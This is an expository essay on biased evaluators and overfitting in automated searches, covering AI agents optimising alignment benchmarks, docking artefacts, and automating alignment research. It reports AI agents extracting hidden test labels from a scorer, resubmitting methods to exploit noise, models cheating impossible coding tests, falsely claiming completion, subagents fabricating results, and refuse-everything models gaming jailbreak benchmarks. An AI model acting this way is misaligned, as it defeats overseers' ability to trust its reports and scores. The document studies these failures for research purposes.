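The datasets included separate test questions that were harder or came from another source. Methods that used patterns in the data still did well on these questions, because the researchers had built them in a similar way to the other questions and the same patterns appeared in both. The researchers had therefore used the chat data, which was harder to exploit, for the main search. The two methods they transferred came from that search, so these methods are less likely to have depended on the shortcuts in mathematics and coding.

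The agents also extracted test labels from the scoring system for the five questions they were least sure about, by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. In a test set of 2,000, five labels would add only about 0.01 to the score, but the method would work for any number of questions. Limiting submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits.

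The test on a production model used a different method, which had scored 0.78. This method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's predictions, and then trains on corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and data, which was within the noise.

The 0.78 could still be correct despite this failure. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's judgments about production data, which were too weak to correct many labels, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them. But the search had scored every method on the same pair of small models, so a method could depend on how those models behave without lowering its score. If a method's true value is its usefulness on other models, this dependence biases the scores, and repeated rescoring on the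 original pair can't reveal it.

### Optimising several benchmarks at once

Chen and colleagues made the evaluator harder to exploit. They studied ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open-weight model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

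The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean across them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. If a method failed to improve the result on even one benchmark, its score was zero. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

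In one of the single-benchmark searches reported in an appendix, agents optimised only Open Prompt Injection. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one of the other prompt-injection benchmarks and −11.9% on another, where it was worse than the untrained model.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers), each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimised for. Its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, so nearly all the gain was specific to the benchmark the team had optimised for.

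The researchers also identified one of the biases in this experiment. A benchmark of harmful requests gives a high score to a model that refuses everything, so they rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without this check, the search would have favoured models that refuse almost everything.

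### How much of the gain was real?

All ten top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods had no real effect, and each was equally likely to do better or worse, all ten would do better about once in 1,000 times.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. They had used the held-out benchmark to pick which leading methods to audit, and none of their choices depended on the audit results. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

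Two audits give a rough idea of how much of the benchmark gain carried over. For prompt injection, the winner lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. It had closed 79% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks, so the gain seems to have carried over in full. For deception, the winner closed 82% of the benchmark gap but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. The two scales aren't equivalent, because the audit score is based on the worst moment in a conversation. Even so, a user who relied on the benchmarks would probably expect much more honesty than the model showed in the audit.

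The same audits covered weaker methods from each search:

| Method's rank in the search | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and moving from there to the top added little or nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations: the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, the small models may have reached their limit, or returns may still be growing, but slowly. Selection for benchmark-specific tricks would produce the same pattern, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. With 100 audits per method, the deception winner could be anywhere from 0.65 points safer than the middle method to about 1.1 points less safe.

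Another pair of searches shows that a method can score higher on the benchmark but do worse in the audit. The researchers repeated two searches with an added rule that a language model had to judge each method sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audit than the original winner and barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the best score was 41% with and without the rule, but the method found with the rule was far safer in the audit. Each search was run only once.

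Random error also accounts for part of the headline scores. Chen and colleagues warn that each winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, another case of the optimizer's curse. The benchmarks average about 200 questions. If the untrained model gets half of them right, the standard error is at most about 7 points of the gap on one benchmark and 3.5 points on an average of four. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look about 9 points better than it is. That is a small part of the 82% for deception but could be a third of the 26% for sycophancy. The real methods differed in quality, which reduces the effect, but chance differences between training runs increase it.

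The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts and excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Taking the better of two scores for the same method adds about 2 points under the same assumptions. One such rerun reached the top three of its ranking, but no attempt to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer did.

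The number of attempts also affects the comparison with people. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers made proposals for. But the researchers submitted 30 ideas in total and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

### Biases that the checks could share

A held-out benchmark can miss a bias that it shares with the optimised ones, as happened in the prompt-injection experiment. The winner that failed on two other benchmarks still closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the official held-out benchmark. A researcher who looked only at InjecAgent would have concluded that optimising a single benchmark worked well. InjecAgent and Open Prompt Injection both hide instructions in material that the model has to process, which may be why the method transferred.

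The bias towards refusal is similar. StrongREJECT was the held-out benchmark for jailbreaks in the main experiment, and the single-benchmark runs show that a model can score very well on it while refusing harmless requests. Only a test that includes harmless requests could detect those refusals.

For two of the ten failures, the held-out questions came from the same benchmark that the agents were optimising. The power-seeking methods were tested on new games from the same collection of text adventures, and the privacy methods were tested on a different regulation from the same legal benchmark. Any consistent mistake in how those benchmarks label behaviour would affect both the optimised and held-out scores. The other eight failures are better evidence because their held-out questions used different datasets or formats.

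The audit uses new scenarios, which protects against memorised formats, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and rated them. Some of the optimised benchmarks also use a language model as judge. Earlier findings about correlated errors between judges suggest that if those judges favour a certain style of refusal or apology, Sonnet might favour it too. Human ratings of a random sample of the conversations would show whether this matters.

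Chen and colleagues also deliberately matched the held-out benchmark to the mechanism the agents had worked on. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, which is different from lying on instruction. Success on the held-out benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of deception.

The search could also select methods that worsened qualities the evaluator measured only loosely. A method failed the capability check only if its confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's. In practice, this required a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Noise could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten. The methods probably made the models slightly worse at following instructions,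 and the check was too imprecise to prevent it.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

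### Luck and a missing shortcut in a search for rewards

Metoyer's search is small enough to separate luck from other errors. The search was for intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses an agent receives for events such as seeing something new, on top of the reward for completing its task. The agents were learning to use keys and open doors in simple grid worlds. Each candidate reward was defined by twelve numbers that set how much the agent gained from a new view, picking up or dropping an object, or opening a door or box, and how quickly each bonus became available again.

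CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws new candidates near earlier successful ones, tried 120 rewards. A random search tried another 120. Each candidate's score was its agents' average success rate throughout training, across three runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then gave the top three from each method ten new runs per task and chose one winner from each. Both winners had another 20 runs per task in a final evaluation. The last column below shows the average across the two tasks in that evaluation.

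| Finalist | Search score | Re-evaluation | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no. 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | |
| CMA-ES, no. 113 (winner) | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| CMA-ES, no. 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | |
| Random search, no. 57 (winner) | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |
| Random search, no. 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | |
| Random search, no. 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | |

During the search, all three CMA-ES finalists ranked above all three finalists from random search. In the new runs, the CMA-ES finalists fell and the random-search finalists rose, reversing that order.

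Selecting candidates with lucky scores can explain why the finalists' scores fell. The variation between runs in the final evaluation implies that a three-run search score for the CMA-ES winner has a standard error of about 0.06. The best of 40 equally good candidates would therefore score about 0.12 too high, and the finalists' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18. CMA-ES is especially prone to this because its later candidates are similar, so luck has more influence on which comes first. Judging by their numbers, two of the finalists also came from the same generation, so they shared random seeds and any luck in them.

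Random candidates differ more in quality, so we would expect their finalists' scores to fall less, but this can't explain why scores rose. Metoyer notes that the two groups had different seeds in the re-evaluation and that differences between processors added noise, but tested neither explanation. The random-search winner's score then dropped from 0.632 to 0.581 in the final evaluation, which suggests that its re-evaluation had been lucky. The two winners were almost equal by that point, so CMA-ES's lead of 0.08 during the search had been mostly luck.

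The winners of the two searches scored equally on the training tasks, but on a new task with several closed doors, the CMA-ES winner scored 0.457 and the random-search winner 0.298. An agent with no intrinsic reward scored 0.004, so both searches had found something useful. A reward that Metoyer had designed in earlier work scored higher, at 0.768, but on this task it used information about which door and object mattered.

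The shortcut test checked for a different kind of fault. Metoyer retrained agents with the winning CMA-ES reward on one of the original tasks and added a free action that immediately gave them all the intrinsic reward then available. Their score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only four of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 without the shortcut. Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the reward's formula.

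The likely reason is that this reward counts only the first pickup, drop and door opening in each episode. Once the agent uses the shortcut, those useful events add no more reward. Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent acting at random would.

Rerunning the original tasks with new seeds could not have revealed this weakness, because those tasks did not contain the shortcut. The search had not selected for the weakness either, since no candidate could gain from an action that didn't exist. The test shows that a high score is not evidence of resistance to an exploit that was absent from the search, even if the score stays high on re-evaluation and transfers to a new task.

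### Docking billions of molecules

Experiments can check the results of drug discovery searches independently of any model. In docking, a program fits each molecule in a virtual library into a pocket of a target protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make some of the high-scoring molecules and measure whether they bind. Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has studied what happens as these libraries grow.

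*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* compares two searches for molecules that block β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The chemists tested 44 of the 99 million molecules in the smaller search and 1,521 of the 1.7 billion in the larger one. The larger search had twice the hit rate, which is the share of tested molecules that blocked the enzyme, and its hits were more potent. It also found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because the chemists tested 35 times as many molecules.

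The hit rate of the smaller search is uncertain. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only once the samples included several hundred. If five of 44 molecules had worked, the 95% interval for the hit rate would be about 4% to 25%. A doubling is therefore plausible but not precisely measured.

Comparing molecules within a search gives better evidence that the score tracks true value. In the larger search, hit rates and potency rose steadily as docking scores improved. *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* had earlier tested 549 molecules against a dopamine receptor and also found that hit rates fell almost steadily as scores got worse. Across most of the range, choosing molecules more strictly by score finds better ones.

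The very top of the ranking is less reliable. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that the best scores improve with the logarithm of the library's size, so each tenfold expansion adds about the same amount. But simulations and real searches suggest that artefacts, molecules that score well only because of a fault in the scoring, take up more of the top ranks as libraries grow. The kind of artefact varies between proteins.

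This can happen even if artefacts remain equally rare. Suppose one molecule in ten million is wrongly scored above all the genuine candidates, and chemists test the top 100. A library of 100 million contains about ten such molecules, which would take up a tenth of the tests. A library of 1.7 billion contains about 170, enough to fill all 100 tests.

*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* introduces a search that runs in rounds, each docking molecules similar to the best-scoring ones from the previous round. This saves computing, but it could also spread a scoring artefact, because molecules similar to one that wrongly scored well may be misscored for the same reason. Between rounds, a chemist can check which molecules the search is favouring and why.

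The group's remedy for artefacts is to rescore the top molecules with a different method. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested rescoring with models that treat the surrounding water differently and with detailed simulations of binding energy. An artefact that scores well because of a fault in the docking score should score worse under a method without that fault. On nine proteins for which it was already known which molecules bind, rescoring pushed down high-ranking molecules that didn't bind and left true binders mostly unaffected. The Practical Fragments blog post about the work, *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), compares this with the standard advice to combine several methods in laboratory screening.

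A second score solves only part of the problem. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (2025) tried methods ranging from simple formulas to machine learning and quantum mechanics. None reliably separated binders from inactive molecules across all the laboratory tests considered. The two results are compatible if rescoring can catch gross errors but can't rank the plausible molecules that remain. Chemists still have to make and test those molecules.

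## What can be tested when the quality sought cannot be measured?

Chemists can make a high-scoring molecule and check whether it binds, but some searches have no such test. If AI agents propose thousands of ways to keep future AI systems safe, nobody can release each system to see whether it does harm. When no evaluator ever observes true value, part of the bias cannot be detected from scores, however many are collected.

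### Two explanations for the same scores

A research funder has a language model grade proposals. A proposal that uses a familiar method gets 80 points, and one that uses an unfamiliar method gets 74. At least two explanations fit these scores:

| | Familiar proposal | Unfamiliar proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 80 | 74 |
| No bias | true value 80 | true value 74 |
| Ten-point bonus for familiarity | true value 70, bonus 10 | true value 74, no bonus |

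The better proposal is different in each case, but the scores are the same, and so is any ranking or correlation that the funder calculates from them. The earlier model of a score shows why. For any number c,

S = V + bA + e = (V + cA) + (b − c)A + e

A true value of V with a bias of b therefore produces the same scores as a true value of V + cA with a bias of b − c. Scoring more candidates doesn't help, because the scores match for every candidate. Earlier methods avoided this problem by using outside information about V, such as a doctor's ratings or the assumption that two versions of an answer were equally good.

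The funder can still test whether the result depends on familiarity. It could describe the same method in less familiar terms and grade the proposal again. If the score fell by more than six points, the other proposal would win. The funder would then know that familiarity decided the result, but not whether familiarity should have counted. A familiar method might deserve some credit because researchers already know how it fails.

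Contradictions also reveal errors, even when the proposals' true value is unknown. If a judge reverses its preference when two proposals swap places, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, unless the proposals are equally good. A judge that reverses on 28% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 14% of its verdicts. The actual error rate may be higher, because a judge can also prefer the worse proposal in both orders.

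### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, drawn in 2024 by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria and a right answer that experts reliably agree on, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

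Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard to write a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so adding reviewers would not correct the errors.

Science has often corrected such mistakes by trial and error. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on trial and error, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Charlie Griffin similarly argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that the most direct feedback is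 often the least safe to obtain.

The paper's main example is an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Someone has to judge how much each test in an artificial setting reveals about the system's behaviour in the world, and then combine many such results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that both steps can go badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

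### What review leaves behind

Suppose 60 of 100 research reports are sound, 30 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, and approve everything else. They approve 71 reports, of which three have an obvious flaw and eight have a subtle one.

Review cut the share of flawed reports from 40% to 15%, but the share of flaws that were subtle rose from 25% to 73%. If a second team of equally good reviewers checked the approved reports, it would catch only 39% of the remaining flaws, compared with the 72.5% that the first team caught.

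Human research goes through the same filter, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the effect is stronger for AI agents because training on human approval teaches them to produce whatever reviewers approve. The reviewers in the example approve 80% of subtly flawed reports. If they approved only 70% of sound ones, perhaps because honest results look less impressive, training would favour the subtle flaws, whereas if they approved 90%, it would favour sound work. Review of this kind always concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are weakest, but whether training also makes those errors more common depends on how often reviewers approve sound work.

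*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. An agent that learns to win approval could produce the same kind of flaw by leaving out a failed experiment. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some of the catches may have come from systems that criticise almost everything.

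Records of the work make omissions easier to find. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test in which auditors looked for hidden methodological errors in AI-generated research. They were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript, little better than guessing on a balanced set, and 81.5% of the time when they also saw records of how the work was done. The paper also reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions in the worst configurations tested.

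These results support the claim that reviewers miss many errors. Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that current models misbehave on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The researchers accept that people can easily catch many such errors today.

Other steps of the argument have little data to support them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model that it is being tested. They also expect some future arguments to be too hard for any human to follow. These predictions are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewed AI research contains more undetected errors than reviewed human research. A direct test would be to put both through the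 same review and then check them against a reliable answer.

### Ten studies with one assumption in common

A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

A calculation shows how much the shared theory matters. Suppose that the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before any studies, and that a safe system passes each study 90% of the time. If the theory is right, a dangerous system passes each study 45% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous system also passes each study 90% of the time. The results are otherwise independent. The table gives the probability that the system is dangerous after it has passed every study.

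| Studies passed | Ignoring the chance that the theory is wrong | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9.1% |

After ten studies, an analyst who treats them as independent underestimates the probability that the system is dangerous by a factor of more than 90. Another 90 studies of the same kind would hardly reduce that probability, because if a dangerous system passed the first ten, the theory they depend on is probably wrong. A single study that was just as informative but didn't depend on the theory would reduce the probability from 9.2% to 4.8%.

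Shared assumptions can come from the agents, which may have the same weights and training data, from reviewers with the same blind spots, or from standard research methods. Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal these assumptions. If two people each toss a coin, any two of the statements "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match" are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can depend on one another in this way. Choosing a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the result depends on who chose them.

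There is some evidence that agents' research is correlated. Earlier tests found that AI judges from different companies share many errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents without assigned research directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs. Assigning each agent a different direction largely prevented this. Neither result compares agents with human researchers, who also follow trends, so the claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research still lacks direct evidence.

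### Could progress on measurable problems carry over?

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic because he thinks people can evaluate much of this research fairly well. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement improved.
- In normal science, they also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and can test those judgements with further experiments or mathematics.
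- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, because no test is available when they need to decide.

Carlsmith classifies much of alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of judging quality. He proposes automating that part first, then using it to run large numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating the conceptual part. His aim at this stage is to get AI systems that can match the best human experts to actually do so, which is a lower standard than finding the truth about superhuman AI.

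For this plan to work, people must be able to judge the empirical research without first settling the harder conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the two separate so neatly, since even an automated safety test involves decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. Evaluation methods that work on questions with known answers must also work on questions without them. Finally, building the automated researcher must not require major conceptual advances that people can't evaluate. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this but accepts that a safety case is partly a conceptual project.

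Wen and colleagues argue that a general method for training a strong model on a weak model's labels would also help with problems that have no measurable score, because people could then supervise a stronger model even where their own judgement was unreliable.

This requires a method that works far beyond the data and models on which the agents found it, and the transfer results so far are mixed. The mistakes people make on hard questions must also resemble the weak model's mistakes in the experiment. If people consistently overrate familiar methods, a strong model might learn that preference as easily as it learns the intended task. The experiment can detect such a failure because it has correct labels, but nobody could calculate the score on a problem without them.

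Leike, a co-author of that study, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Their best guess was that their techniques gave little help because the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning. If so, the tasks researchers can score may not be representative of those they can't. Leike nevertheless thinks solving hard fuzzy tasks is not necessarily critical for automating alignment research.

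### Tasks that an expert can judge

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for an expert. In the publisher's case, people without medical training could choose among AI-written answers, with and without help from a second AI system. A doctor's ratings would serve as the true value. Carlsmith suggests a similar test in which physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce its recent results with the help of an AI system that hasn't seen those results.

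Such a test measures how far a method closes the gap between novices and experts. To apply the result to questions no expert can answer, researchers have to assume that experts' mistakes on those questions resemble novices' mistakes on the easier ones. They also have to assume that the AI system performs similarly on both, which is doubtful because AI systems have learned from what experts have already written.

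Sometimes no single expert can judge a whole task, but each can rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such partial judgements. Suppose each medical question has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer then has a one-in-three chance of being ruled out, so if specialists rule out 10% of a model's answers, about 30% are wrong. This works only if the specialists are right about what they exclude and exclude every wrong answer equally often. The question must also have a right answer, which many fuzzy tasks lack.

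Planted errors, like Litvak's, are another way to provide a known answer. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without warning them, although its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. If reviewers miss simple planted errors, they will probably miss harder natural ones. A high catch rate is less informative, because the errors that remain after outputs are selected for approval may be harder to find than any the experimenters thought to plant.

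### Research that the model has not seen

Researchers can use completed but unpublished research to test how an AI system handles a real open-ended question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' results and scored them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

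The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms the experts later made. But it mostly returned a "weak reject", which was too generous, and it mixed serious problems with minor ones. One of the outside AI tools recommended acceptance of early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

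Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to win approval by hiding or misrepresenting results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Reviewers could see the faults in these papers, which doesn't support the idea that agents' errors are already too subtle for people to find. This is only weak evidence about more capable agents, or about agents trained on reviewers' verdicts.

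We can treat the original authors' scores as true value only if those authors would recognise a good answer different from their own. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Scores from independent experts who didn't know who had written each paper would be a useful check. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol found similar failures, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents succeed.

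Predicting the results of finished experiments allows much larger samples. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of research ideas and recorded which one had worked better on benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair was published after the main model's training data ended. Without special training, older models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on similar pairs from public leaderboards.

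These tests measure whether a judge can predict which idea will score higher on a benchmark. A funder could use them to choose a judge only if benchmark success also indicated the kind of value the funder wanted. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for training. A model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests hasn't necessarily learned to design a test that detects dishonesty. If the existing tests are poor, predicting their results more accurately won't help.

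### Judges with opposite biases

The funder can use two judges to find out how much their biases differ, even if it trusts neither. Suppose one judge adds b₁ points per unit of familiarity and the other adds b₂. When they score the same proposals, true value cancels from the difference between their scores, which changes with familiarity at a rate of b₁ − b₂. This rate doesn't reveal the size of either bias, and adding a third judge doesn't solve the problem because it introduces another unknown bias along with another difference.

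Agreement between two judges is more informative if their biases run in opposite directions. Suppose one judge favours familiar methods, the other favours unfamiliar ones, and both prefer the unfamiliar proposal. The first judge prefers it despite a bias against it, so its true value must be higher. If both preferred the familiar proposal, the second judge's preference would support the conclusion that the familiar one is better. If the judges disagree, either proposal could be better.

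The argument holds only if the funder knows the direction of each bias, random error is too small to change the preference, and the judges share no other bias that matters. The funder might learn the directions from tasks with known answers, but a judge's bias could change on harder tasks. Both judges might also favor confident writing, which could explain their agreement.

### When competent judges disagree about what is good

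So far, each proposal has had a single true value that nobody could observe, but sometimes there may be no such value. Suppose two doctors agree on every medical fact in a set of answers, but one thinks an extra hundred words should raise an answer's score by 0.3 points because patients need detail, while the other thinks it should lower the score by 0.3 points because patients stop reading. The publisher's grader adds 0.5 points per hundred words, so its length bias is 0.2 by the first doctor's standard and 0.8 by the second's. Against the average of their views, the bias is 0.5, but neither doctor holds that average view.

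More ratings would measure each doctor's standard more precisely but wouldn't show which standard to use. The publisher has to decide whom the answers are for. The publisher can still separate some kinds of error from a difference in standards. If a doctor rates the same answer differently on two occasions, the difference is random error. If the doctors agree once both have seen a missing fact, they probably differed in knowledge. A disagreement that persists may come from different values or from a consistent mistake by one doctor, and the publisher can't determine which from repeated ratings.

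Real review data usually mix all of these. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions. Out of 100 papers, each would accept 25, and about half of those would be the same, so about 25 papers would be accepted by only one committee. The experiments show that a single committee's verdict is an unreliable reference for measuring a grader's bias, but they don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from different ideas of good research.

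Researchers often test an automated judge against a single "gold" label that combines several human ratings of each item, which hides disagreement among the raters. If six doctors call a blunt answer good and four call it bad, the majority label is "good". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that existing validation methods can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those selected by methods that allow for ambiguity and disagreement.

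Carlsmith notes that experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so anyone who calls research "top-human-level" has to specify whose standard they are using. In some fields, experts agree more about quality than about conclusions. Philosophers, for example, can often agree that an objection is strong while disagreeing about whether it succeeds. A test based on how strong they judge objections to be would have a more stable standard, but it wouldn't show which philosophical position is right.

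When several standards are defensible, the funder can report which candidates win under each one. Suppose experts score four proposals for rigour and novelty:

| Proposal | Rigour | Novelty | Wins when novelty's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 4 | below 40% |
| L | 7 | 7 | 40–60% |
| M | 4 | 9 | above 60% |
| N | 6 | 6 | never |

If competent judges give novelty between 30% and 55% of the weight and rigour the rest, only K or L can win. The funder can therefore reject M and N without settling the judges' disagreement. It might then choose L, because L scores at most 0.5 points below K in that range, while K can score as much as 0.75 points below L. That choice is also a value judgement, because it prioritises avoiding the largest loss.

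The range shows how much the winner depends on the weights. To treat it as the full range of good choices, the funder must assume that the list of criteria is complete and the scores are unbiased. If K's rigour score included two undeserved points for a familiar method, its true rigour would be 7, the same as L's. L would then be better whenever novelty had any weight, and only the bias would make K a possible winner.
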